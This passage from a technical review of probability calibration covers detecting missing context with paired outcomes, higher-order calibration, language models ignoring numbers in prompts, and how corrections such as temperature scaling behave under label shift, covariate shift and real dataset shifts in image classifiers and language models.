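| After also supplying the release number | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Two outcomes for the same case, both right | 36% | 45% | 45% |

None of these rows shows where the inflated 0.95 came from. The first test for that is to compare log loss on training data with log loss on held-out data from the same source. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that in networks large enough to fit all their training examples, ECE falls to zero on training data, while on test data it ends up close to the test error. This happens because a network that has fitted every training label is nearly 100% confident everywhere, so on new data its confidence exceeds its accuracy by about its error rate. Networks too small to fit everything had almost no gap in ECE between training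 and test data.

If the scores are just as inflated on the training data, overfitting is not the cause. Training on log loss would have lowered them, so a later training stage with another objective, such as reinforcement learning in post-training, is a more likely cause. If the scores are fine on training data and on held-out data from the same period but too high on today's questions, the mix of cases has probably changed. People outside the company that trained a model often can't make this comparison because they don't have the training data.

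A large gap between training and held-out loss proves overfitting but doesn't rule out missing context, and missing context makes overfitting more harmful. A network that memorizes outcomes its input predicts only 60% of the time will be nearly certain about new cases and wrong on at least 40% of them. If the input had fully determined the outcome, the same network could have fitted every training label and still been right on most new cases.

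The next step is to recalibrate on held-out data and measure the remaining loss. In this example it is 0.24, no better than always stating 60%, so the score doesn't discriminate at all. When the remaining loss is close to zero, there is little reason to look for missing facts.

If it isn't, one can estimate Perez-Lebel and colleagues' lower bound on the grouping loss. A bound clearly above zero shows that the input contains information the score leaves out. But the decisive fact may be missing from the input itself, so a bound of zero doesn't show that the model had all the information it needed.

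If an evaluator suspects that a particular piece of context is missing, they can add it to the input, but they have to refit the correction before measuring calibration again. Adding irrelevant text of the same length is a useful control. The extra text may also change the answers, so measuring its effect on the confidence scores alone requires keeping the original answers and only rescoring them.

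Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, ran a clean version of this test. He gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra written descriptions of 500 three-sided dice with known biases and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls of each. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the three faces, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

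| Description of the die | Average error | Stated confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak hint | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Direction of the bias | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Strong description | 0.007 | 14.8 |

Without a description, the model gave each face a probability of one third. If no face is favoured across the dice as a whole, that forecast is calibrated, even though it is far off for a typical die. A strong description removed nearly all of the error, so missing context had caused it. The model's stated confidence would have led to a different conclusion, because it was highest with no description, and adding only that the die was weighted cut it to almost zero without changing the error.

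### Two outcomes for the same case

Often nobody knows which facts are missing, but observing two independent outcomes for each case can still show how much they matter. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, or the model may be unable to tell scans that clearly call for a cast from scans that clearly don't. If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels are positive either way. But if two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

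Let Q be the true probability for a case. If the two outcomes are independent once the case is fixed, both are positive with probability Q². Averaged over all cases with the same score, this gives

$$P(Y_1 = Y_2 = 1) = \mathbb{E}[Q^2] = (\mathbb{E}[Q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

In the software example, suppose a freshly generated answer has a 90% chance of being right for any question about the old release and a 30% chance for any about the new one. Two answers to the same question are both right with probability (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. If every answer had a 60% chance instead, the probability would be 0.36. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of Q, which is also how much the release number would lower the Brier score.

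Averaging (Y₁ − 0.6)(Y₂ − 0.6), whose expected value is the variance of Q, estimates that variance more precisely than counting how often both answers are right. When Q doesn't vary, the average has half the standard error of the count. With 100 pairs, the average's standard error is then 0.024, so a true variance of 0.09 would stand out clearly.

The method detects only facts that stay the same across the two outcomes. Suppose users leave out the release number. If we generate two answers for one user and try both on that user's installation, the release is the same for both, and both answers are right 45% of the time. If we try the second answer on the installation of another user who typed the same question, the two releases are unrelated, and both answers are right only 36% of the time. That is the rate expected by chance, so the method no longer detects the missing release number.

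The outcomes also have to be independent. Grading one answer twice with the same answer key always gives the same result, so the outcome appears to involve no chance. With language models, it is easy to generate and grade a second answer, but the score then has to predict whether a new answer to the question will be right, as P(IK) does, rather than whether one particular answer is right.

### Training a model on pairs

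Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build this idea into training. Their model predicts two independent responses to the same input and sees the first before predicting the second. If it already knows the true probabilities, seeing the first response doesn't help. If it doesn't, the first response is a clue to what it is missing, and a calibrated model will use it. Let p(y) be the probability the model gives to response y, and p(y | y) the probability it gives to y as the second response after seeing y as the first. Then

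$$V(y) = p(y)\,\bigl[p(y \mid y) - p(y)\bigr]$$

If the model is calibrated on pairs, V is the variance of the true probability among cases the model can't tell apart. In the software example, p is 0.6 for a right answer. When the release matters, seeing one right answer raises the probability of a second to 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, so V = 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.6) = 0.09. When every answer has a 60% chance of being right, the probability stays at 0.6 and V is zero.

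V also bounds the error on individual cases. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true probability differs from p by more than √(V/β) in at most a fraction β of cases. With V = 0.0005, at least 95% of cases lie within 0.1 of the prediction. With V = 0.09, the interval that the inequality guarantees will cover even 90% of cases extends 0.95 in each direction, so it excludes almost no possible probabilities.

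The ratio C = p(y) / p(y | y) limits how often the model produces a response that could never be correct. Write p for p(y), and suppose the true probability Q is zero in a share h of the cases. Q must then average p/(1 − h) in the rest, so the mean of Q² is at least p²/(1 − h). That makes p(y | y) at least p/(1 − h), so h is at most 1 − C. In the example, C is 0.8, so a right answer is impossible for at most 20% of the questions.

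Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small images, each labelled by at least 50 people. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image. The table compares each method's prediction of its own error with its actual error. Both errors are squared differences from the annotators' label frequencies, summed over classes.

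| Method | Predicted, standard | Actual, standard | Predicted, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP (a network with a Gaussian-process output) | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pair training, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble measures uncertainty by how much its eight networks disagree. Its actual error nearly tripled on the harder task, but the networks agreed as much as before, probably because they all had the same gaps in what they had learned. Pair training tracked the increase in error closely and did not reduce accuracy.

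There is less evidence on language. Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer with 19 million parameters to make true statements about requested digits of π, such as "That's an even number". The share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts, and filtering by C accepted more responses at a lower error rate than filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and in rare cases it was around 10,000.

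In another test, the model imitated an expert who could always see a dangerous patch on a frozen lake, while the model sometimes couldn't. When the patch was hidden, C was low for paths that might cross it. Pairs can reveal this kind of missing context only if both expert paths in a pair come from a lake with the patch in the same place.

### Higher-order calibration

Pairs of outcomes give the mean and variance of Q, but not its whole distribution. For example, if Q is 90% in half the cases and 30% in the other half, the pair frequencies are the same as if Q were 75% in 80% of cases and zero in the rest. A third outcome per case distinguishes the two distributions, because all three outcomes are right 37.8% of the time under the first and 33.8% under the second.

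Ahdritz and colleagues extend this to any number of outcomes. Their models predict a mixture of probabilities, such as "half of these cases have a probability of 0.9 and half 0.3". Such a model has higher-order calibration if each predicted mixture matches the distribution of true probabilities among the cases that receive it. The mixture then correctly divides the expected loss after recalibration into a part that comes from lumping different cases together and a part that would remain even if the model could tell them apart.

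One way to do this is a form of post-hoc calibration that takes all held-out cases with the same score, collects k independent outcomes for each, computes the share of positives in each case, and outputs the list of shares as the prediction. The prediction is still a function of the score, so it can't distinguish between cases with the same score. Users learn that half of the answers are probably bad and that the deciding fact is worth finding, but not which answers are bad.

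Two outcomes per case are enough to split the Brier score into its parts, but splitting log loss takes more. The number of cases needed grows quickly with the number of options. For yes-or-no outcomes, Ahdritz and colleagues' general guarantee implies that about 1,000 pairs of outcomes per score level are enough to estimate the distribution of pairs to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. With ten options and ten labels per case, the guarantee requires about 13 million cases per level.

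Their own experiment used far fewer, an average of 50 images per group. They divided the CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by predicted class and confidence and fit the mixtures to 5,000 images. The estimates of how much the annotators really disagreed still improved as the number of labels per image grew well beyond two. Images with mostly removable uncertainty tended to show objects that were closely cropped or seen from odd angles, but that people recognized easily. Images with mostly irreducible uncertainty tended to be blurred or otherwise ambiguous.

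For many outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, a second independent observation doesn't exist. Where one does, collecting it may cost as much as labelling a new case. Johnson and colleagues' method corrects an existing variance estimate without assumptions about the data, but it also needs held-out pairs, and they demonstrated it with a million.

Lail's method needs only the labels that already exist. It treats each predicted probability as equivalent to a certain number of labels and adds the real ones. For example, if a prediction of 60% counts as five labels, three of them positive, and five real labels are all positive, the new estimate is (3 + 5)/10 = 80%. A small regression learns how many labels a prediction is worth. On the dice, the resulting estimate of the model's ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with its actual error and only 0.08 with the true randomness of the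 die. But the regression used information about which dice had informative descriptions, which is rarely available in real data.

Lail used the method on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, to choose the 10% that most needed more labels. This removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing the pairs with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can detect gaps in a model's knowledge on real data. Lail, who works for the company Composo AI, tested only one model.

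### Context that is present but ignored

A model can have the information it needs in its input and still fail to use it. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o a story in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. The probability of drawing red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o assigned a 99.7% probability to "red" as the next word. The prompt contained both numbers, so missing context doesn't explain the error.

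Lovering and colleagues tested twelve models on 165,000 such colour problems and two smaller sets. They measured how far each model's probabilities were from the correct ones, with zero being perfect. The table shows some of the colour results, along with those for simple rules that need no model.

| Rule or model | Distance |
|---|---|
| 70% on the more numerous colour | 0.15 |
| Random probabilities | 0.27 |
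| GPT-3.5, the best model | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 |
| 100% on the more numerous colour | 0.47 |
| Yi-1.5-34B, the worst model | 0.55 |

Temperature scaling could hide much of this failure. If a model always puts 99.7% on the more numerous colour, a temperature of about 6.9 lowers that to 70% and cuts the distance from roughly 0.47 to 0.15. But the model would still give red 70% whether the bag held 98 blue marbles or 17, when the correct probabilities are about 50% and 85%. Someone who looked only at the average improvement might conclude that the model had been overconfident and was now fixed.

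Other errors did not depend on the numbers. When the prompt mentioned purple first and white second, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple in all 100 combinations of numbers tested, including those with more white marbles. No temperature can move white above 50% in those cases. This also suggests an easy way to check for ignored context without labels, by changing the fact in the prompt and seeing whether the score moves as it should.

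Lovering and colleagues assume that next-word probabilities ought to match the chances in the story, which is debatable. Wagner and Abend pointed out that a model that has to give one best answer may be right to assign all the probability to the more likely option. However, the prompts for the chat models did ask for probabilities that matched the numbers. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the sizes of the errors may be out of date. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) found a similar pattern in somewhat newer models. With five samples per prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat both answered "heads" every time they were asked to flip a coin and "4" every time they were asked to roll a die.

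If the prompt already contains the fact the model needs, repeating it is unlikely to help much. But if the model misreads the evidence in a consistent way, a correction fitted on other cases can recover some of the loss. In one example from *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), a language model had to infer which of two states, A or B, produced five pieces of evidence. It put almost all its probability on B, which matched two literal cues in the prompt, although the five pieces together favoured A. A correction fitted on separate data restored much of the missing probability for A.

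Further training can also teach a model to use such numbers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports fine-tuning twelve models from four families on artificial prompts that asked for samples from mathematical distributions. The models' outputs then followed the requested distributions much more closely, including for types of distribution not in the training data. The improvement also carried over to requests in ordinary language.

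## Whether corrections survive a change of data: image classifiers

A correction fitted to one set of data often has to work on another. For example, the temperature that calibrated the software answers was far too high once the documentation was in the prompt. Researchers have studied this problem longest in image classifiers, because they can blur a photograph or take X-rays from a different hospital and still know the right label.

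### Three ways the data can change

Call the data used to fit a correction the source, and the data on which people then rely on it the target. Each case has an input x and a true class y, and the probability of the pair factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. A clinic may start to see older patients, while patients with the same scan still have the same chance of being ill. Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) stays the same, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms don't change. Label shift also alters p(y | x), but the new class frequencies fully determine the change. Any other change in p(y | x) is a change in the relation between input and outcome, as when doctors adopt a new definition of the disease.

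Which description fits often depends on what causes what. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is a natural assumption in diagnosis. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the same assumption makes no sense in weather forecasting, because today's atmosphere causes tomorrow's rain.

Unlabelled inputs from the target data are enough to correct for covariate shift if the source data covers every kind of input in the target. They are also enough to correct for label shift if every class occurs in the source and the classifier can tell the classes apart to some degree. They can't show whether the relation between input and outcome, p(y | x), has changed, because the same inputs are compatible with any such relation.

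Missing context can turn a harmless shift into one that nobody can detect this way. In the software example, accuracy falls from 60% to 42% when the new release's share of the questions grows from half to 80%. If the questions include the release number, this is covariate shift, and counting release numbers reveals it. If users leave the number out, the questions look the same as before, and only new labels would show the drop in accuracy.

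### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on scans from a group in which half the patients are ill, and it gives one patient a probability of 0.8. A screening programme then uses it on a population in which only 10% are ill. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{p_t(1\mid x)}{p_t(0\mid x)} = \frac{p_s(1\mid x)}{p_s(0\mid x)} \cdot \frac{p_t(1)/p_s(1)}{p_t(0)/p_s(0)}$$

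Here s is the source and t is the target. The last factor is (0.1/0.5)/(0.9/0.5) = 1/9, so odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. The correction adds ln(1/9), about −2.20, to every logit.

| Score at a base rate of 50% | Right score at a base rate of 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.03 |

Temperature scaling cannot produce these values because it cannot move a score across 50%. Platt scaling can, with a = 1 and b = −2.20, but fitting b in the usual way requires labels from the target data.

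The formula is exact for any score calibrated on the source, even one with a large grouping loss. The score is a function of x, so if p(x | y) stays the same, the distribution of scores within each class does too. AUROC depends only on those two distributions, so neither the shift nor the correction changes it. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even a perfect source classifier needs this correction.

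With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. Like the offset in the earlier yes-or-no example, this can raise accuracy.

The new base rate can be estimated without target labels. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones in the source data, and 26% of all patients in the target data. If π is the share of ill patients in the target data, then 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.26, which gives π = 0.1. *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture* (2024) describes the general version, which inverts the full table of how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class.

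Another method chooses the class frequencies that make the model's scores on the target data most likely. It uses the scores and not just the decisions, so the scores have to be calibrated on the source data first. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that this method, after calibration with an offset for each class, outperformed two methods that retrain the model. Ordinary post-hoc calibration is useful here even though it can't handle the shift alone.

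The estimate goes wrong if p(x | y) changes as well. Suppose the screening programme uses a different scanner, and the classifier now flags 40% of healthy patients and 44% of all patients. The same equation then gives π = 0.4, and the score of 0.8 becomes 0.73 when it should be about 0.31 or lower. The user can't detect this error from the flag rate alone.

### Reweighting for new inputs

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting. One gives each labelled source example the weight w(x) = p_t(x)/p_s(x) and fits the correction to the weighted loss. If ℓ is the loss on an example, then

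$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell] = \sum_{x,y} p_t(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell = \sum_{x,y} p_s(x)\,w(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell = \mathbb{E}_s[w(x)\,\ell]$$

so the weighted source loss has the same expected value as the loss on the target. When the new release's share grows from 50% to 80%, labelled answers about it get a weight of 1.6 and those about the old release 0.4. The weighted share of right answers is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.42, which is the correct figure for the target, and it took no new labels. A correction with an offset can then move every score to 0.42.

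Such a correction improves calibration but not discrimination. A model that gave 0.9 for the old release and 0.3 for the new one wouldn't have needed it, since those scores are right whatever the mix of releases. A score equal to the true probability p(y | x) stays calibrated under any covariate shift. A calibrated score with grouping loss can lose its calibration under such a shift, because the average outcome among cases with the same score depends on which cases are common.

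Importance weighting fails where the source has no coverage. If a third release comes out and no labelled question concerns it, there is nothing to weight, and the source data are compatible with any accuracy on it from 0% to 100%. Thin coverage makes the estimate noisy. If 10 of 1,000 labelled questions concern a release that makes up half the target, each of the 10 gets a weight of 50, and the weighted estimate is about as noisy as one from 40 labels. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists coverage and an unchanged p(y | x) as the two requirements, and warns against concluding that p(y | x) has changed because one attempt at weighting fails.

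Coverage is the main obstacle with corrupted photographs, because a set of clean images contains no foggy ones to weight more heavily. Fog may also hide the object completely. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes this loss of evidence from ordinary covariate shift. Losing evidence raises the irreducible loss, so even a perfect forecaster who saw only the foggy image would have to be less confident.

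### The 2019 benchmark

The standard reference on corrections under shift is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They trained networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 80 distorted versions of each test set, made with 16 kinds of corruption (blur, for example) at five levels of intensity. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, creating the shift by replacing entries in the data with random ones, which destroys evidence.

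The temperature was fitted on clean data only. The main alternative to temperature scaling was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The table gives quartiles over the shifted versions of each dataset. The Brier score here sums the squared errors for all classes, so it can reach 2.

| Data and method | ECE, lower quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | Brier score, median |
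|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.392 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.299 |
| ImageNet, no correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.733 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.726 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.667 |
| Advertisements, no correction | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 | 0.385 |
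| Advertisements, temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 | 0.391 |
| Advertisements, ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.366 |

On the two image datasets in this study, temperature scaling still did better than no correction at every quartile, although people often cite the study as proof that it fails under shift. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by more than half. But it fell further behind the ensemble as the corruption grew, and it did harm on the advertisement data.

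Part of the ensemble's advantage was better discrimination. It had the highest accuracy on corrupted images, and temperature scaling can't change accuracy. On the advertisement data, its ECE was no better than the uncorrected model's, but it had the best Brier score and, at most levels of shift, the best AUROC. The ten networks were trained on the same images, so the ensemble had no extra data, but they learned different things from them. Their disagreement on a new image is information that a single network's score doesn't contain. Size alone doesn't explain the gain, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium and heavy corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit of ten.

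### When a correction does harm

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) repeated this kind of test on six ImageNet networks, three of them from a later generation (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the later three were underconfident, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues had found in 2017. ConvNeXt got 86.2% of the images right but had an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling cut this to 0.016, and cut the ECE of the Vision Transformer, an older design, from 0.038 to 0.021.

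The next test used images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, with the correction still fitted on clean images. As the corruption grew, the uncorrected ECE of the older networks rose, while that of the later ones fell. Temperature scaling helped the later networks at the two mildest levels. At the two most severe levels, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

The earlier model with two normally distributed classes can account for both results. In that model, a measures how well the log-odds separate the classes, s is their spread within each class, and the scores are calibrated when s = a. Suppose corruption lowers a but leaves the network as confident as before, so s doesn't change. On clean images, an overconfident network has s = 4 and an underconfident one has s = 1.5, both with a = 2. The fitted temperatures, 2 and 0.75, bring both networks to s = 2. The table shows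 s/a, the factor by which the log-odds are too extreme.

| | Clean, a = 2 | Mild shift, a = 1.5 | Severe shift, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident network, no correction | 2 | 2.67 | 4 |
| Underconfident network, no correction | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Either network, after temperature scaling | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |

Shift makes scores too high relative to accuracy. A temperature above 1 lowers them, so it still helps, though not enough. If the scores were too low on clean images, the correction is a temperature below 1, which raises them and so adds to the error under shift. This fits the results of Hekler and colleagues, who tested correction on two sets of new photographs, one of them chosen to be hard for a ResNet. Correction still helped ResNet and the Vision Transformer on both sets, but it made EVA worse on both. ConvNeXt improved on the milder set and got worse on the harder one.

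An underconfident network can look robust because, as the table shows, its ECE falls under mild shift. This happens because the overconfidence caused by the shift offsets the network's underconfidence, not because the network has learned anything about corrupted images. Mattei and Loureiro's suggestion to forbid temperatures below 1 would prevent the harm, but it would leave ConvNeXt's ECE at 0.094 on ordinary photographs. Under severe shift, the later networks still had a lower ECE after correction than the older ones, so correction harmed them only in comparison with leaving them uncorrected.

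### Real changes of hospital, scanner and place

Artificial corruption may be a poor guide to the data changes that occur when a classifier is in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, used eight tasks with natural shifts. In one, they trained classifiers on mammograms from one scanner and tested them on mammograms from others. Other tasks changed the institution for chest X-rays and eye scans, the staining for tissue samples, and the location for wildlife photographs. In another, they trained on photographs and tested on images that included sketches and clip art. In four of the eight tasks, class frequencies changed along with the images, so the shifts were neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift.

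They trained 420 models, some from random weights and others from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images. They combined five training losses, some designed to limit confidence, with ten post-hoc corrections.

With a post-hoc correction, no specialized training loss was consistently better than ordinary log loss, which extends Wang and colleagues' earlier finding to shifted data. Without a correction, the choice of loss mattered, and combining label smoothing (training on slightly softened labels) with a penalty on overconfident outputs gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks for models trained from scratch.

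### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

For single models, Roschewitz and colleagues got the best results by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set. They labelled each one as equally likely to belong to every class. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones worked well. Models corrected with these outliers were better calibrated under shift than models corrected without them on all eight tasks, including the medical ones.

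In temperature scaling, outliers labelled with equal probability for every class raise the fitted temperature T, because the best prediction for them is also equal probability for every class. Suppose a two-class model gives its answer log-odds of 3 on every image, which is a confidence of 95.3%, and 90% of its answers are right. Without outliers, the fitted T is 1.37, which lowers the confidence to 90%. With one outlier for every ten images, and counting each outlier as half right, the apparent accuracy is (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5)/1.1, or 86.4%. The fitted T is then 1.62, and the confidence falls to 86.4%. If accuracy drops to 75% at a new hospital, this confidence is 11.4 points too high, compared with 15 points when T is fitted without outliers, but it is 3.6 points too low on data like the source.

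Roschewitz and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice. On several tasks, the methods that did best under shift were worse calibrated on unshifted data, sometimes substantially. The texture photographs contain no information about the new scanner or hospital. Using them builds in the expectation that unfamiliar images will turn up, but we can only guess how much caution that justifies.

In principle, fitting a correction with outliers could do more, by allowing it to detect unfamiliar images and lower only their scores. One method in the study, designed for use with outliers, sets a separate temperature for each image from the overall size of its logits. Plain temperature scaling with the same outliers did at least as well. This suggests that most of the gain came from lowering confidence on all images, which improves calibration but does almost nothing for discrimination. Another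 method set each image's temperature by its distance from familiar images in the network's internal representation. It helped considerably on mammograms, made little difference on three other tasks and made results worse in some combinations on the tissue samples.

### Calibrating before or after ensembling

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles of three models. Under shift, the ensembles were better calibrated than their members, whichever correction was used. Their Brier scores improved even more clearly, partly because the ensembles were more accurate. Fitting a temperature to each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on shifted data than fitting one temperature to the average, but the second method gave a lower ECE on unshifted data for five of the tasks.

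A likely reason is that averaging lowers confidence where the members disagree. Suppose three calibrated two-class models each assign 90% to the class they choose. If they all choose the same class, its average is 90%, but if one chooses the other class, the majority's choice averages (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3, or 63%. Disagreement should become more common on unfamiliar images, so the ensemble's confidence falls there without labels for those images. On familiar images, however, three models that agree are right more often than any one of them, so the average is too low. A temperature fitted to the average corrects this by raising the scores, and it raises them on shifted data too.

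Adding outliers often made ensembles worse, on both shifted and unshifted data. Disagreement among the members had already lowered the confidence scores, and the outliers probably lowered them too far. This suggests using outliers for a single model and ordinary temperature scaling for the members of an ensemble.

### Broader pretraining

Models that started from foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, with or without shift and whichever correction was used. Pretraining on a broader set of images gave them new information, and it improved accuracy and Brier score as well as ECE. To check that size wasn't responsible, Roschewitz and colleagues compared the same network design with and without pretraining, and only the pretrained version had the advantage. Among models trained from scratch, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. Post-hoc correction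 with outliers still helped the pretrained models, and the best results came from ensembles of pretrained models, each calibrated before being combined.

The benefit seems to depend on what the pretraining covered. Hekler and colleagues adapted ImageNet networks to skin images and then corrupted those images. The later designs lost their unusual behaviour, and their ECE rose with the error rate, as it did for older designs. Hekler and colleagues attribute the robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on vast numbers of similar photographs.

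Pretraining an encoder on the same kind of images doesn't guarantee that the correction will survive a change of data either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) on satellite and aerial images. Some had been pretrained on such images and others on everyday photographs. For each encoder, they trained a simple classifier on its output, fitted T on 400 clean images and then added artificial clouds.

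| What the encoder had learned from | ECE, clean | ECE, moderate cloud | ECE, moderate cloud, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The classifiers were nearly calibrated on clean images, so the fitted temperatures must have been close to 1, and scaling by them had almost no effect under cloud. The encoders trained on satellite images had a larger ECE than the other group under every type and level of corruption. The two groups also differ in design and size, so the pretraining images may not be the cause. Lehmann and colleagues left their encoders unchanged, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues trained theirs further on each task, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

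Ensembles helped only partly. For one encoder, an ensemble that had lowered the ECE under moderate cloud raised it under the heaviest cloud. Its five members were classifiers built on the same encoder, so they all lacked whatever information the encoder had lost. A Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

The 16 encoders' average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10% of answers raised the accuracy of the rest. Under heavy cloud that gain almost disappeared, because many wrong answers had confidence scores as high as those of the right ones.

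## Whether corrections survive a change of data: language models

An image classifier usually does one job, but the same language model may answer exam questions and forecast elections. The subject, the language, the wording of the prompt and the date can all change after someone has fitted a correction. These changes are rarely pure covariate shift or pure label shift. A new task changes both the questions and the model's accuracy, and a given confidence score may no longer correspond to the same share of correct answers.

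### Changing the prompt

In-context learning adapts a model to a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how this affects calibration in Meta's LLaMA models, which are now long out of date. When the 30-billion-parameter model classified film reviews as positive or negative, a single example raised its accuracy from 61% to 93% but also raised its ECE from 0.083 to 0.163. With eight examples, accuracy rose to 96% and ECE fell to 0.080.

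They then tried several corrections on LLaMA-2-7B. They fitted T on prompts without examples and used it on prompts with examples, and they fitted a separate T for each number of examples. They also tried scaling-binning, which fits a smooth function, sorts its outputs into ten bins and replaces each output with its bin's average. The table shows some of the resulting ECEs.

| Task and number of examples | No correction | T from prompts without examples | T for this number of examples | Scaling-binning for this number |
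|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1 | 0.223 | 0.216 | 0.197 | 0.007 |
| Film reviews, 4 | 0.060 | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.004 |
| News topics, 1 | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.009 |
| News topics, 4 | 0.085 | 0.107 | 0.073 | 0.005 |

Across four tasks and five numbers of examples, the borrowed T lowered the ECE in 11 cases and raised it in 9, including all five cases for news topics. But the change of prompt can't fully explain this, because a T fitted for the right number of examples often did little better. This may be because a single example pushes the model towards that example's label. Temperature scaling can't undo this, because it keeps the labels in the same order.

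Zhang and colleagues judged the corrections by ECE, which favours methods that bin. Scaling-binning looks far better by that measure, but their comparison doesn't show how much binning reduced discrimination.

In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found miscalibration with every method they tried for adapting a model to a task with little data. Combining the model's predictions over several versions of the prompt or the examples improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. As with the image ensembles, disagreement among the predictions can lower confidence on a difficult question without labels for similar questions.

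### From general instructions to exam questions

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that no single temperature suits all of a language model's tasks, so the model itself should change. Their method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own scale and offset. It trains the model's weights to minimize log loss on the training data under those adjustments, and chooses the adjustments to make its predictions on separate inputs as spread out as possible. Minimizing log loss is meant to protect accuracy while spreading out the predictions lowers confidence.

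They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all post-trained with human preferences. The source data were Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with replies, and the target was a mixture of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows the ECE on the exam questions. The fourth column comes from a separate test that used exam questions for calibration too.

| Model | No correction | T from Alpaca | T from exam questions | CALM trained on Alpaca |
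|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
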